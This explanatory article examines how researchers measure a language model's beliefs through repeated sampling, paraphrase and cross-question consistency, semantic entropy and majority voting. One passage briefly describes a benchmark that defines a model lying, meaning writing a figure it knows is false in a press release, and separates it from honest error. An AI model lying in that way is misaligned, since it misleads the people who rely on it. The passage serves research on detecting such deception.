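# Self-consistency and cross-question consistency as measures of a language model's beliefs

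## The two kinds of consistency and how they became tests of belief

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, including by answering questions. Researchers commonly check what such a model takes to be true in two ways. They can ask it one question many times and count how often the answer stays the same, or ask it several related questions and see whether the answers fit together. A model can give the same answer to a question every time and still contradict that answer when asked a related question.

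In a small example from *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), the question-answering model Macaw answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, although it had just answered that a swallow is not a fish. When the researchers put the earlier answer in front of the question, Macaw switched to no. The example is an illustration rather than a measurement, since the same diagram also lists "a swallow is a fish" among the wrong beliefs that a correcting program would flip.

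The two answers contradict each other only given a further premise, for instance that a swallow is a bird and birds have no gills. Having gills does not by itself make an animal a fish, since tadpoles have them too. Kassner and colleagues wrote such premises into their test as weighted rules, with a penalty for breaking each one, because general statements about animals and plants have exceptions.

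Kassner and colleagues used a single answer to each question and a confidence score, but suppose someone asked Macaw each question 30 times and got "not a fish" 30 times and "has gills" 30 times. The model would be perfectly consistent on each question, but its two answers could not both be true of a bird.

### Sampling and temperature

A model's answers to the same question can differ because it generates text partly at random. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. An answer generated this way is called a sample.

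Temperature controls how randomly a model draws each token. If the model gives token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of drawing that token is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose a question has a one-token answer, and at a temperature of 1 the model answers "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, so the model answers "no" almost 99% of the time. Raising it to 2 takes the square root of the odds, 3 to 1, so the model answers "no" 75% of the time. Because the same model can give such different results, a figure for how often it repeats an answer means little without the temperature.

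At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should be identical, but in practice they can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order changed with the number of requests the server was handling at once. When the engineers removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical.

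Queens is part of New York City, so at that point the 1,000 texts differed in wording but agreed on the fact. Anyone who counts repeated answers has to decide whether to compare the wording or the fact. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements by models, compares only the person, place or organisation that answers the question.

Testers can no longer always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value. Outsiders can still repeat a prompt on these models, but they cannot match the temperature of an earlier study or vary it to see how much the result depends on it.

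### From repeating a question to acting on the answer

Self-consistency, in the narrow sense used from here on, is how often a model gives the same answer when a tester runs the same prompt many times. Cross-question consistency is whether a model's answers to different but logically related questions can all be true together. Paraphrase consistency, which falls between the two, is whether a model gives the same answer to different wordings of one question.

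| Test | Example | Consistent result |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, repeated | "Does a swallow have gills?", 30 times | The same answer every time |
| Paraphrase | "Are gills part of a swallow's body?" | The same answer |
| Negation | "Do swallows lack gills?" | The opposite answer |
| Entailed or related question | "Is a swallow a fish?", "Do birds have gills?" | Answers that can all be true together |
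| Decision | "Design a box for transporting a live swallow" | A design that fits the answer about gills |

The tester has to assume more for tests further down the table. Repeating a prompt requires only a rule for matching answers. In a paraphrase test, the tester assumes that two sentences mean the same thing. In a test with related questions, the tester assumes some background facts, and in a test by decision, also that the model is trying to do the task well. A failure at the bottom of the table therefore has more possible explanations than one at the top. The model may lack the background fact, or may have it but fail to apply it.

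Models handle paraphrase and negation differently. *CAPE* (2025), a study of personality questionnaires given to language models, compares 38 pairs of similar statements ("You take charge" and "You try to lead others") with 73 pairs of opposed ones ("You distrust people" and "You trust what people say"). A similar pair passes if the model's two ratings fall on the same side of the midpoint, and an opposed pair passes if they fall on different sides. The models were consistent on the similar pairs but struggled with the opposed ones. This result calls for some caution because a person might half agree with both statements about trust. Still, a model that agreed with everything would pass every paraphrase test and fail every negation test. Macaw, in the work of Kassner and colleagues, leaned this way and accepted false statements such as "a poodle is a bathroom". It accepted about 98% of the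 true statements about animals and plants, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

When a model is asked related questions, an error can be hard to notice if each answer is read alone. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) reports that Macaw answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?", but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" Kassner and colleagues print a real exchange in which a model called oxygen colourless, then gave its colour as blue, then named oxygen as the gas that plants produce, and then gave the colour of that gas as green.

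Kassner and colleagues measure this with rules of the form "if X is a dog, X has a tail". They take the rules whose "if" part the model accepts and calculate the share whose "then" part it rejects. This share is the inconsistency, τ, and the consistency score is 1 − τ. A model that accepts 50 "if" parts and rejects 10 of the matching "then" parts scores 0.8. A model could score well by denying everything, because it would break very few rules, so the researchers added weaker rules in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …".

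Other studies score whole groups of answers at once, a measure called set-level consistency. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a model one set of premises and several questions about them, then checks whether all the answers could be true together. Some studies require every answer in the group to be correct, while others require only that no answer contradicts another. A group of wrong answers that are consistent with each other passes only under the second standard.

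The test by decision checks whether a model uses a fact in tasks that don't ask about it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They then gave the models tasks that depend on the temperature without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance, which should change if ovens run hotter and wear out sooner.

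### One word, several meanings

Most papers do not use "self-consistency" in the narrow sense above, so a reader comparing them can easily mistake results about one thing for results about another.

The best-known use of the term "self-consistency" is in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), where it names a method for getting better answers. The researchers showed a model a few problems with the reasoning written out, so that it would do the same on a new problem. They drew 40 samples instead of one, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. In their illustration, two different lines of reasoning about the sale of some eggs both give $18 and a faulty one gives another answer, so the method selects $18. The researchers expected sound lines of reasoning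 to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of the much smaller UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%.

A majority vote keeps only the most common answer among a model's samples, so an answer that wins 21 of 40 votes looks the same as one that wins all 40. A measure of agreement, computed from the same samples, distinguishes the two cases. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) keeps both kinds of information. It takes the majority answer to each medical question, from 20 samples for most models, and separately records the share of samples that were right before the vote.

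In the same year as Wang and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues gave "self-consistency" a different meaning, that a model's answers to different inputs should imply logically compatible beliefs. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, also used it to mean that a model's statements don't contradict each other. They trace a narrower definition, giving the same response to prompts with the same meaning, to work by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, before Wang and colleagues used the name for majority voting.

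Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of their own. Hypothetical consistency is a model's ability to predict its own output. A model that names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* when asked for the best film of 2022 should give the same title when asked how it would answer that question. Compositional consistency concerns problems with several steps. The same model should give the same running time whether asked about "the best movie of 2022" or about the film it named. Both kinds compare answers to different prompts, so repeating a single prompt would not test either.

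Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly accepted definition of consistency. Researchers made up definitions to suit their tasks, used very broad ones or gave none, and some of the definitions contradicted each other. The survey sorts them into two families, formal and informal. Formal consistency means following rules of logic. For example, a model should give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and if A implies B and B implies C, a model that accepts A should accept C. Informal consistency includes keeping to the same moral values across situations and agreeing with known facts. Novikova and colleagues question this division in a footnote, where they suggest that factual and moral consistency may also be logical properties.

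Papers published in 2026 still disagreed on what "self-consistency" means. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, use the term for a model giving the same answer across 30 samples of one question, and cite Wang and colleagues for it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it for agreement between what a model produces and how the same model evaluates that output. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to nearly any relation that should hold between responses to different inputs, including resistance to flattering the user and a model's accuracy in describing its own behaviour. Their definition in effect includes cross-question consistency as a special case, while Xu and colleagues' definition excludes it.

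### Why anyone wants to measure belief

One use of consistency is to find errors when nobody has a list of correct answers. *Do I Really Know?* tests a simple version. The model answers once at temperature zero and then several more times at temperature 1.0, and the system returns the first answer only if at least half of the others support it. If a question has a single right answer, two samples that differ cannot both be right. Similarly, if the answers to two linked questions cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, although the conflict does not show which. Pres and colleagues point out that checks of this kind often need no outside source of truth. Agreement does not guarantee that the answers are right, because a model can repeat a mistake or make several mistakes that are consistent with each other.

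Belief also matters for distinguishing a lie from an honest error. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. A model that gets a poverty rate wrong in a press release may not know the rate, or may know it and write a more convenient one. The press release could be identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the model's belief separately.

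A correct answer may also change when the model is in use. The model then reads documents, search results and messages from other programs before it answers, and some of that material is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that many answers that had been correct in all 30 samples became wrong when misleading text was placed beside the question. People who rely on the model need to know in advance which answers will change this way, but counting repeated answers had put all of these in the top class.

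For such purposes, it is enough to start by treating a belief as a lasting disposition that shows up in many answers. Kassner and colleagues expect a system that believes eagles are birds to say so however the question is worded, and to get the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that the answer fits its replies to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will also route a traveller to Paris when asked for directions from the south of France to "the capital". Slocum and colleagues add use in practical tasks and resistance to challenge. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition like this amounts to belief, and about how much incoherence a believer can have. The working notion leaves both issues open,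 but it requires evidence from more than one question. Thirty identical answers about gills show a disposition to answer one question in one way, but they don't test anything else that a belief about swallows would affect.

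## Why a stable answer can still contradict another: the arithmetic

Suppose a tester asks a model, in each of 30 conversations, whether a bridge opened before 1900 and whether it opened in 1900 or later. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes. The answers may be stable or unstable across conversations, and they may fit together or conflict, in any combination.

| | Answers fit together | Answers conflict |
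|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Yes to "before 1900" and no to "1900 or later", every time | Yes to both questions, every time |
| **Unstable** | Yes then no in half the conversations, no then yes in the other half | Each answer is a separate coin toss, so half the conversations contain two yeses or two noes |

A model that agrees with everything, as Macaw tended to, would give stable answers that conflict. A model that picks one of two coherent stories at random in each conversation, and then keeps to it, would give unstable answers that fit together. Asking this second model both questions in one conversation will never reveal a contradiction, but asking them in separate conversations will reveal one half the time, whenever the model picks a different story in each. A result on cross-question consistency is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports whether the questions were asked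 in the same conversation.

When two questions are exact opposites, unstable answers always lead to some contradictions across conversations. They need not when a yes to one question implies a yes to the other, but not the reverse. A model might answer "Did the bridge open before 1900?" with yes half the time and "Did the bridge open before 1950?" with yes every time. Its answer to the first question is unstable but never contradicts its answer to the second, since a bridge that opened before 1950 may or may not have opened before 1900.

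### Separating noise from a lasting gap

For questions with numerical answers, the two kinds of inconsistency can be separated exactly. Let X be the score from 0 to 1 that a model gives when a tester asks how likely a claim is, and let Y be its score for an equivalent question in a separate conversation. Write E for the long-run average of a quantity and Var for its variance, the average squared distance from that average. The average of any squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its average, so

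E[(X − Y)²] = Var(X − Y) + (E[X] − E[Y])².

Because the conversations are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances:

E[(X − Y)²] = Var X + Var Y + (E[X] − E[Y])².

Repeating the first question measures Var X, and repeating the second measures Var Y. Repeating only one of them gives no information about the last term, the cross-question gap. A model that always scores one wording 0.9 and the other 0.2 has zero variance on both, but a gap of (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49.

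In the model with two stories, a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the second bridge question is scored in reverse so that the two scores should match. Each score averages 0.5 and has a variance of 0.25. The gap is zero, but across separate conversations the expected squared difference is 0.5, all of it from instability. Within a single conversation the two scores always match, so the squared difference is zero. The formula above does not apply there because the answers depend on each other, which adds a covariance term.

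Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, extended this separation to many questions at once. They gave six models a short description of a user's preferences and asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In other calls, they described two priced offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change before the user had no preference between them. If all the answers reflect one set of dollar values, the second kind of answer can be calculated from the first by subtraction. For example, suppose the user would pay up to $200 for one room, offered at $180, and up to $300 for another, offered at $250. The first offer leaves the user $20 better off and the second $50, so the second room could cost $30 more before the user stopped preferring it.

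The researchers asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and found the dollar values that best fit the average answers. They proved that the expected squared misfit has two parts: random variation, which shrinks with more repetitions, and lasting disagreement between questions, which does not. All six models failed the joint test of whether a single set of values could explain their average answers.

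For hotels, the best fit missed the average answers by $104 to $247, depending on the model. Random variation is unlikely to explain this. Even if every hotel answer had a standard deviation of $100, Ford and colleagues' formula implies that noise would leave a misfit of only about $24 after 15 repetitions. For flights and apartments, the misfit was much smaller, between 1.6% and 6.1% of the typical price. The test also assumes that a user's dollar value for an item does not depend on how much money the user has left, so a tight budget could make the two kinds of answer differ for good reason. The researchers did not ask people the same questions, and people are also inconsistent about what they would pay.

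### Estimating the gap from a few samples

A tester can only estimate the true averages from samples. The obvious estimate of the gap is the squared difference between the two sample averages, (x̄ − ȳ)², but this is too large on average. Two sets of samples with the same true average will still differ a little by chance, and squaring makes every difference positive, so these differences don't cancel out. With n samples of each question, the expected excess is (Var X + Var Y)/n.

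Caspar Oesterheld, who studies whether consistency can measure a model's competence in philosophy, removes the excess by subtracting an estimate of it:

gap estimate = (x̄ − ȳ)² − (s²<sub>x</sub> + s²<sub>y</sub>)/n,

where s²<sub>x</sub> and s²<sub>y</sub> are the variances of the two sets of samples. Suppose the sample averages are 0.70 and 0.50, both variances are 0.04 and n is 10. The squared difference is 0.04 and the correction is 0.08/10 = 0.008, so the estimate is 0.032. If the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, the estimate would be 0.0004 − 0.008 = −0.0076. A true gap cannot be negative, but the tester should keep the negative number when averaging over many pairs of questions, because replacing it with zero would bring back part of the overestimate.

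Estimates of self-consistency tend to be too high. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, defines the self-consistency error on a yes/no question as the chance that a new sample disagrees with the model's more likely answer. If the model answers yes with probability p, this error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The natural estimate is the share of samples that give the minority answer, but this is too low on average because the same samples determine which answer counts as the majority. A model that answers at random has a true error of 50%, but the estimate averages about 38% with 10 samples and about 43% with 30.

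A study with few samples and no corrections would therefore overstate both the stability of answers and the differences between questions, which exaggerates the contrast between the two measures. More repetitions reduce both errors but leave fewer calls for new questions. For a fixed number of calls, Nowak derives an upper limit on the expected error of the self-consistency estimate and finds the split between questions and repetitions that minimizes this limit. For 1,000 calls, that split is about 20 questions with 50 repetitions each. The calculation does not cover the gap between linked questions.

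Even a perfect estimate of the gap can mislead. A model that gives every claim a score of 0.5 has no variance and no gap, so it appears perfectly consistent even though it doesn't distinguish between claims. Oesterheld therefore divides the gap by the variance of the model's scores across all questions. Suppose model A's scores have a variance of 0.08 and rewording produces an average gap of 0.032, while model B scores nearly everything close to 0.5, with a variance of 0.001 and a gap of 0.002. Model B's gap is one-sixteenth of model A's, but dividing by the variance gives 0.4 for model A and 2 for model B. Two unrelated questions would also give about 2, because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance. Rewording a question therefore changes model B's score as much, on average, as replacing it with a different question would.

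For the model that always answers 0.5, the calculation is zero divided by zero and gives no score, which is reasonable because there is no variation to measure. Oesterheld points out that the measure is still flawed because a model can raise its variance by giving many scores of exactly 0 or 1, which may, if anything, make it easier to score two wordings alike. The same problem arises with labels, since a model that gives everything one label would agree with itself perfectly, so *Flip-Flop Consistency* reports correctness as well as agreement.

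### How voting can make contradictions more common

Taking the most common of many sampled answers, as Wang and colleagues did, removes random variation from each answer but not differences between the answers to different questions. It can also make an occasional contradiction nearly certain.

Suppose a model affirms each of two claims that cannot both be true in 60% of samples. If the samples are independent, the model affirms both claims in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of answer pairs. Taking a majority vote on each question separately raises the contradiction rate to about 57% with 11 samples per question, 76% with 31, and 96% with 101. If the model affirmed each claim in only 40% of samples, voting would instead remove nearly all the contradictions.

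If every conversation were coherent, a model could affirm at most one of the two claims in each, so the two rates could not add up to more than 100% and could not both be 60%. With three linked questions, however, voting can produce a contradiction even when every conversation is coherent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

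| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but most find a valid contract, most find a breach, and most reject liability. Three samples from a language model could show the same pattern.

In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated how often this happens. He assumed that voters are independent and that the probability of holding any given coherent set of views is the same for every voter. These assumptions are simplifications for a court, but they describe repeated samples from one model well. The table gives some of his results for different mixtures of views on the two conditions.

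| Accept both / only the first / only the second / neither | 3 voters | 11 | 31 | 101 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 62% | 91% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 36% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12% | 34% | 44% | 42% | 26% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 30% | 28% | 16% | 0.1% |

If each condition has majority support but fewer than half of the voters accept both, a contradiction becomes certain with enough voters. If more than half accept both, the contradiction eventually disappears. At 31 voters, a tester could hardly tell the rows starting at 49% and 51% apart, but they move in opposite directions as the number of voters grows.

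Ordinary errors can produce this pattern. Suppose both conditions are true, and each sample has an independent 65% chance of being right about each one. Only 42% of samples will then be right about both and conclude that the defendant is liable. A majority vote over many samples will therefore get both conditions right but the conclusion wrong. The majority conclusion stays wrong until accuracy on each condition exceeds the square root of one half, about 71%.

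A tester can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conditions and deducing the conclusion from them, or by voting on whole sets of answers. With either method, the result on a particular question may go against the majority of samples. List and Pettit proved that any procedure that resembles majority voting in a few modest respects will sometimes produce an irrational set of judgments from rational ones.

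### Contradictions that no pair of answers reveals

No two of the majority's findings in the court's verdict conflict, but all three together are contradictory. A valid contract is compatible with no liability if there was no breach, and a breach is compatible with no liability if the contract was invalid.

*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives a simpler example with three statements about a train: it arrives at 8 AM or 9 AM, it does not arrive at 8 AM, and it does not arrive at 9 AM. Any two can be true together, but all three cannot, so a program that compares answers two at a time would miss the contradiction.

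Song and colleagues note that checking pairs can also raise false alarms, because one wrongly reported conflict is enough to label the whole set inconsistent. Thirty statements make 435 pairs. If a checker wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of compatible pairs, and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one conflict in about 99% of consistent sets of that size.

Checking claims in groups of three would solve the problem with the train but not the general problem. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that arbitrarily large sets of claims can be contradictory even when every pair is compatible. Its construction amounts to placing people in too few rooms. For example, suppose there are four people, three rooms, and a claim for each of the six pairs of people that the two are in different rooms. Any five of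 these claims can be true together, but all six cannot, because at least two people must share a room. Even checking five claims at a time would therefore miss the contradiction.

In another of their examples, people sit in a circle, each wearing a red or a blue hat, and there is one claim for each pair of neighbours about whether their hats match. The claims can all be true only if the number of "different" claims is even, because going around the circle must end at the starting colour. Changing any one claim therefore switches the set from consistent to inconsistent or back.

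A tester who finds that a set of claims is inconsistent may want to know which ones are responsible. A calculation by He and colleagues shows how many checks this takes when the tester can submit any group of claims to a perfect judge, which replies only whether they can all be true. Suppose N claims contain a single hidden conflict of k claims. There are C(N, k) possible conflicts, the number of ways to choose k claims from N. Each reply is yes or no, so q replies can distinguish at most 2<sup>q</sup> possibilities. In the worst case, the tester therefore needs at least log₂ C(N, k) checks, rounded up. For a conflict of three among 30 claims, there are 4,060 possibilities and the minimum is 12 checks.

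The QuickXplain algorithm comes close to this minimum by repeatedly splitting the set in half while taking the claims in the other half into account. The number of checks it needs grows in proportion to k log N, so finding one small conflict takes few checks. Finding all of them may take many more, because the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of claims. Finding the smallest set of claims whose removal restores consistency is also NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. In practice the judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes add to the uncertainty.

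### What chance alone would produce

A consistency score means little unless the tester knows what a model with the same accuracy would score if its answers were independent. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n questions in a group right with probability p<sup>n</sup>. At 90% accuracy, it would get five linked questions all right only about 59% of the time. A score of 59% on such groups would therefore be no evidence that the model has particular difficulty with logical links.

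*BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, applies the "all correct" standard to repeated runs, counting a question as consistent only if the model answers it correctly in all 10. The paper describes the reasoning of a model with 80% accuracy and 50% consistency as partly random. If the model had an 80% chance of answering correctly each time it saw any question, it would get all 10 runs right on only 11% of questions. If it were always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, its consistency would be 80%. A consistency of 50% shows that the model is reliable on many questions and unreliable on others.

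Two matching wrong answers raise an agreement score as much as two right ones. If a model answers each of two equivalent yes/no questions correctly with probability p, and its answers are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 90.5% at 95% accuracy and 58% at 70% accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study comparing vision models with people, uses the 90.5% figure to show that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. A more accurate model will thus appear more consistent even if its answers are independent.

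With more than two options, wrong answers can differ from each other, so chance agreement is lower. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) allows for this by assuming that errors are spread equally across the wrong options. At 70% accuracy with four options, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52%.

Kappa, a common correction, subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the difference by its maximum possible value. If two answers agree 95% of the time and chance would give 90.5%, kappa is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. With the same baseline, 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.05, although the answers rarely differ. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains models to give the same answer to different prompts, reports raw agreement partly for this reason. Publishing raw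 agreement with the chance baseline lets readers compare the two.

The right baseline for a test of whether a group of answers can all be true together depends on how the questions are linked, so neither formula gives it. Suppose a model judges "A or B", "not A" and "not B" true or false by tossing a coin, where A and B could both be true. There are eight possible sets of answers. Only one is entirely correct, so the model would pass a test of correctness 12.5% of the time. Four are logically possible, one for each combination of truth values for A and B, so it would pass a test of joint possibility 50% of the time. If the tester looked for conflicts only among the statements the model accepts, it would pass 87.5% of the time.

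The baseline also depends on the facts. A model that is right on each of the three statements 80% of the time, independently, gets all three right 51% of the time. Its answers are jointly possible 58% of the time if A and B are both false, 70% if exactly one is true, and 78% if both are true. Answers to two benchmarks could therefore be equally accurate but differ considerably in consistency because the questions differ. A tester can estimate the baseline by asking each question in a group in a separate conversation and counting how often the combined answers could all be true. Comparing this rate with the rate for answers given together in one conversation would show whether the model fits its answers to each other.

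## Asking one question many times: what agreement predicts and misses

Repeating a question is an easy way to find out where a model is guessing. A factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that has learned the answer should keep giving it, while a model that is guessing should give different answers in different samples. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked about the molecular target of the drug sotorasib. Given the same prompt, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The paper calls such errors confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling.

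A model's sampled answers tend to disagree more when the model is wrong. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, drew 10 answers to each of about 8,000 trivia questions from the open model OPT-30B and counted the different meanings in each set of 10. The average was 1.9 for questions the model got right and 3.9 for questions it got wrong.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings rather than different wordings. The calculation has three steps.

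1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other. A second language model makes this judgement, and it sees the question as well, since the word "Paris" implies nothing on its own.
3. Work out the probability p of each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the groups.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of

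−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94.

Merging the two answers that mean Paris leaves two groups, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and lowers the entropy to 0.33. The entropy would be zero if every answer had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if there were 10 equally likely answers that all had different meanings.

A group's probability can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answers. Some companies do not reveal token probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that uses each group's share of the samples, and it worked about as well. With nine samples for Paris and one for London, this version also gives an entropy of 0.33.

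The grouping step can make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues compared its decisions with their own labels for 300 answers, and it agreed with them 93% of the time on trivia questions and 96% on questions about a passage. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that gave the launch date of a British television service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

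### How well it finds errors

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the 2023 experiments, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on questions about a passage. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best results, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

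Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, with 10 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Its average AUROC was 0.79. Entropy without grouping scored 0.69, as did a classifier that used the model's internal state, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. They also tested semantic entropy on biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. A program split each biography into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions. Semantic entropy over the new answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

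Two comparisons from 2026 give much lower scores. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on the same answers from the same models, with five samples per question for the methods that need them. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors, averaged over eight sets of questions.

| Detector | What it uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
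| Semantic entropy | Five samples | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | Internal state, plus training on labelled answers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On all four models, the token probabilities of a single answer were a better predictor than the spread of five samples. *BEACON* (2026) reports a similar score of 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, and 0.82 for a classifier that combines semantic entropy with 30 other measurements.

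The older and newer figures are not directly comparable. Farquhar and colleagues removed the supporting passages from their questions because the models made too few errors to study with them. Li and colleagues used half as many samples, kept passages in several of their question sets, and included multiple-choice questions, where errors may be less arbitrary. Their main results cover models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size), so the strongest models of 2026 could behave differently. Still, the detector's score fell from 0.79 to about 0.6 when the questions and models changed, so it is not a general test of whether an answer is right.

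### How often models repeat an answer

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question 10 times at each of three temperatures. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A model counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. They tested 18 different models, which the paper counts as 26 because eight took both tests. Most small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, were consistent on roughly 50% to 85% of questions at their best temperature. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters, tested only on MMLU-Redux, were consistent on 96% to 99%.

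The standard of nine out of 10 is less strict than it looks. If a model chooses one option on a question 80% of the time, it has a 38% chance of meeting the standard, and the chance rises to 74% if it chooses that option 90% of the time.

Some results from MMLU-Redux show how consistency relates to accuracy. When the answers to a question varied, they count as right if the most common one was correct.

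| Model | Temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Varied, right | Varied, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.7 | 49% | 12% | 15% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 2% | 4% |

For the smaller model, agreement becomes better evidence that an answer is right as the temperature rises. Its consistent answers were right 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 86% at 1.0, because the added randomness made its answers vary on many questions where its preference was weak. But at 1.0, only half of the questions still had a consistent answer. For the larger model, agreement barely separates right answers from wrong ones, since the model was consistent on 98% of questions at the lowest temperature.

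A higher temperature does not always help. BioMistral-7B, a model adapted for medicine, gave consistent answers to 75% of the MedQA questions at a temperature of 0.3, but only a third of those answers were right. At 0.7 it gave consistent answers to 34%, and only a fifth were right. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that models may have seen the benchmark questions in training, which would make memorized answers look like reliable knowledge. The concern is greater for the larger models, which have more training data.

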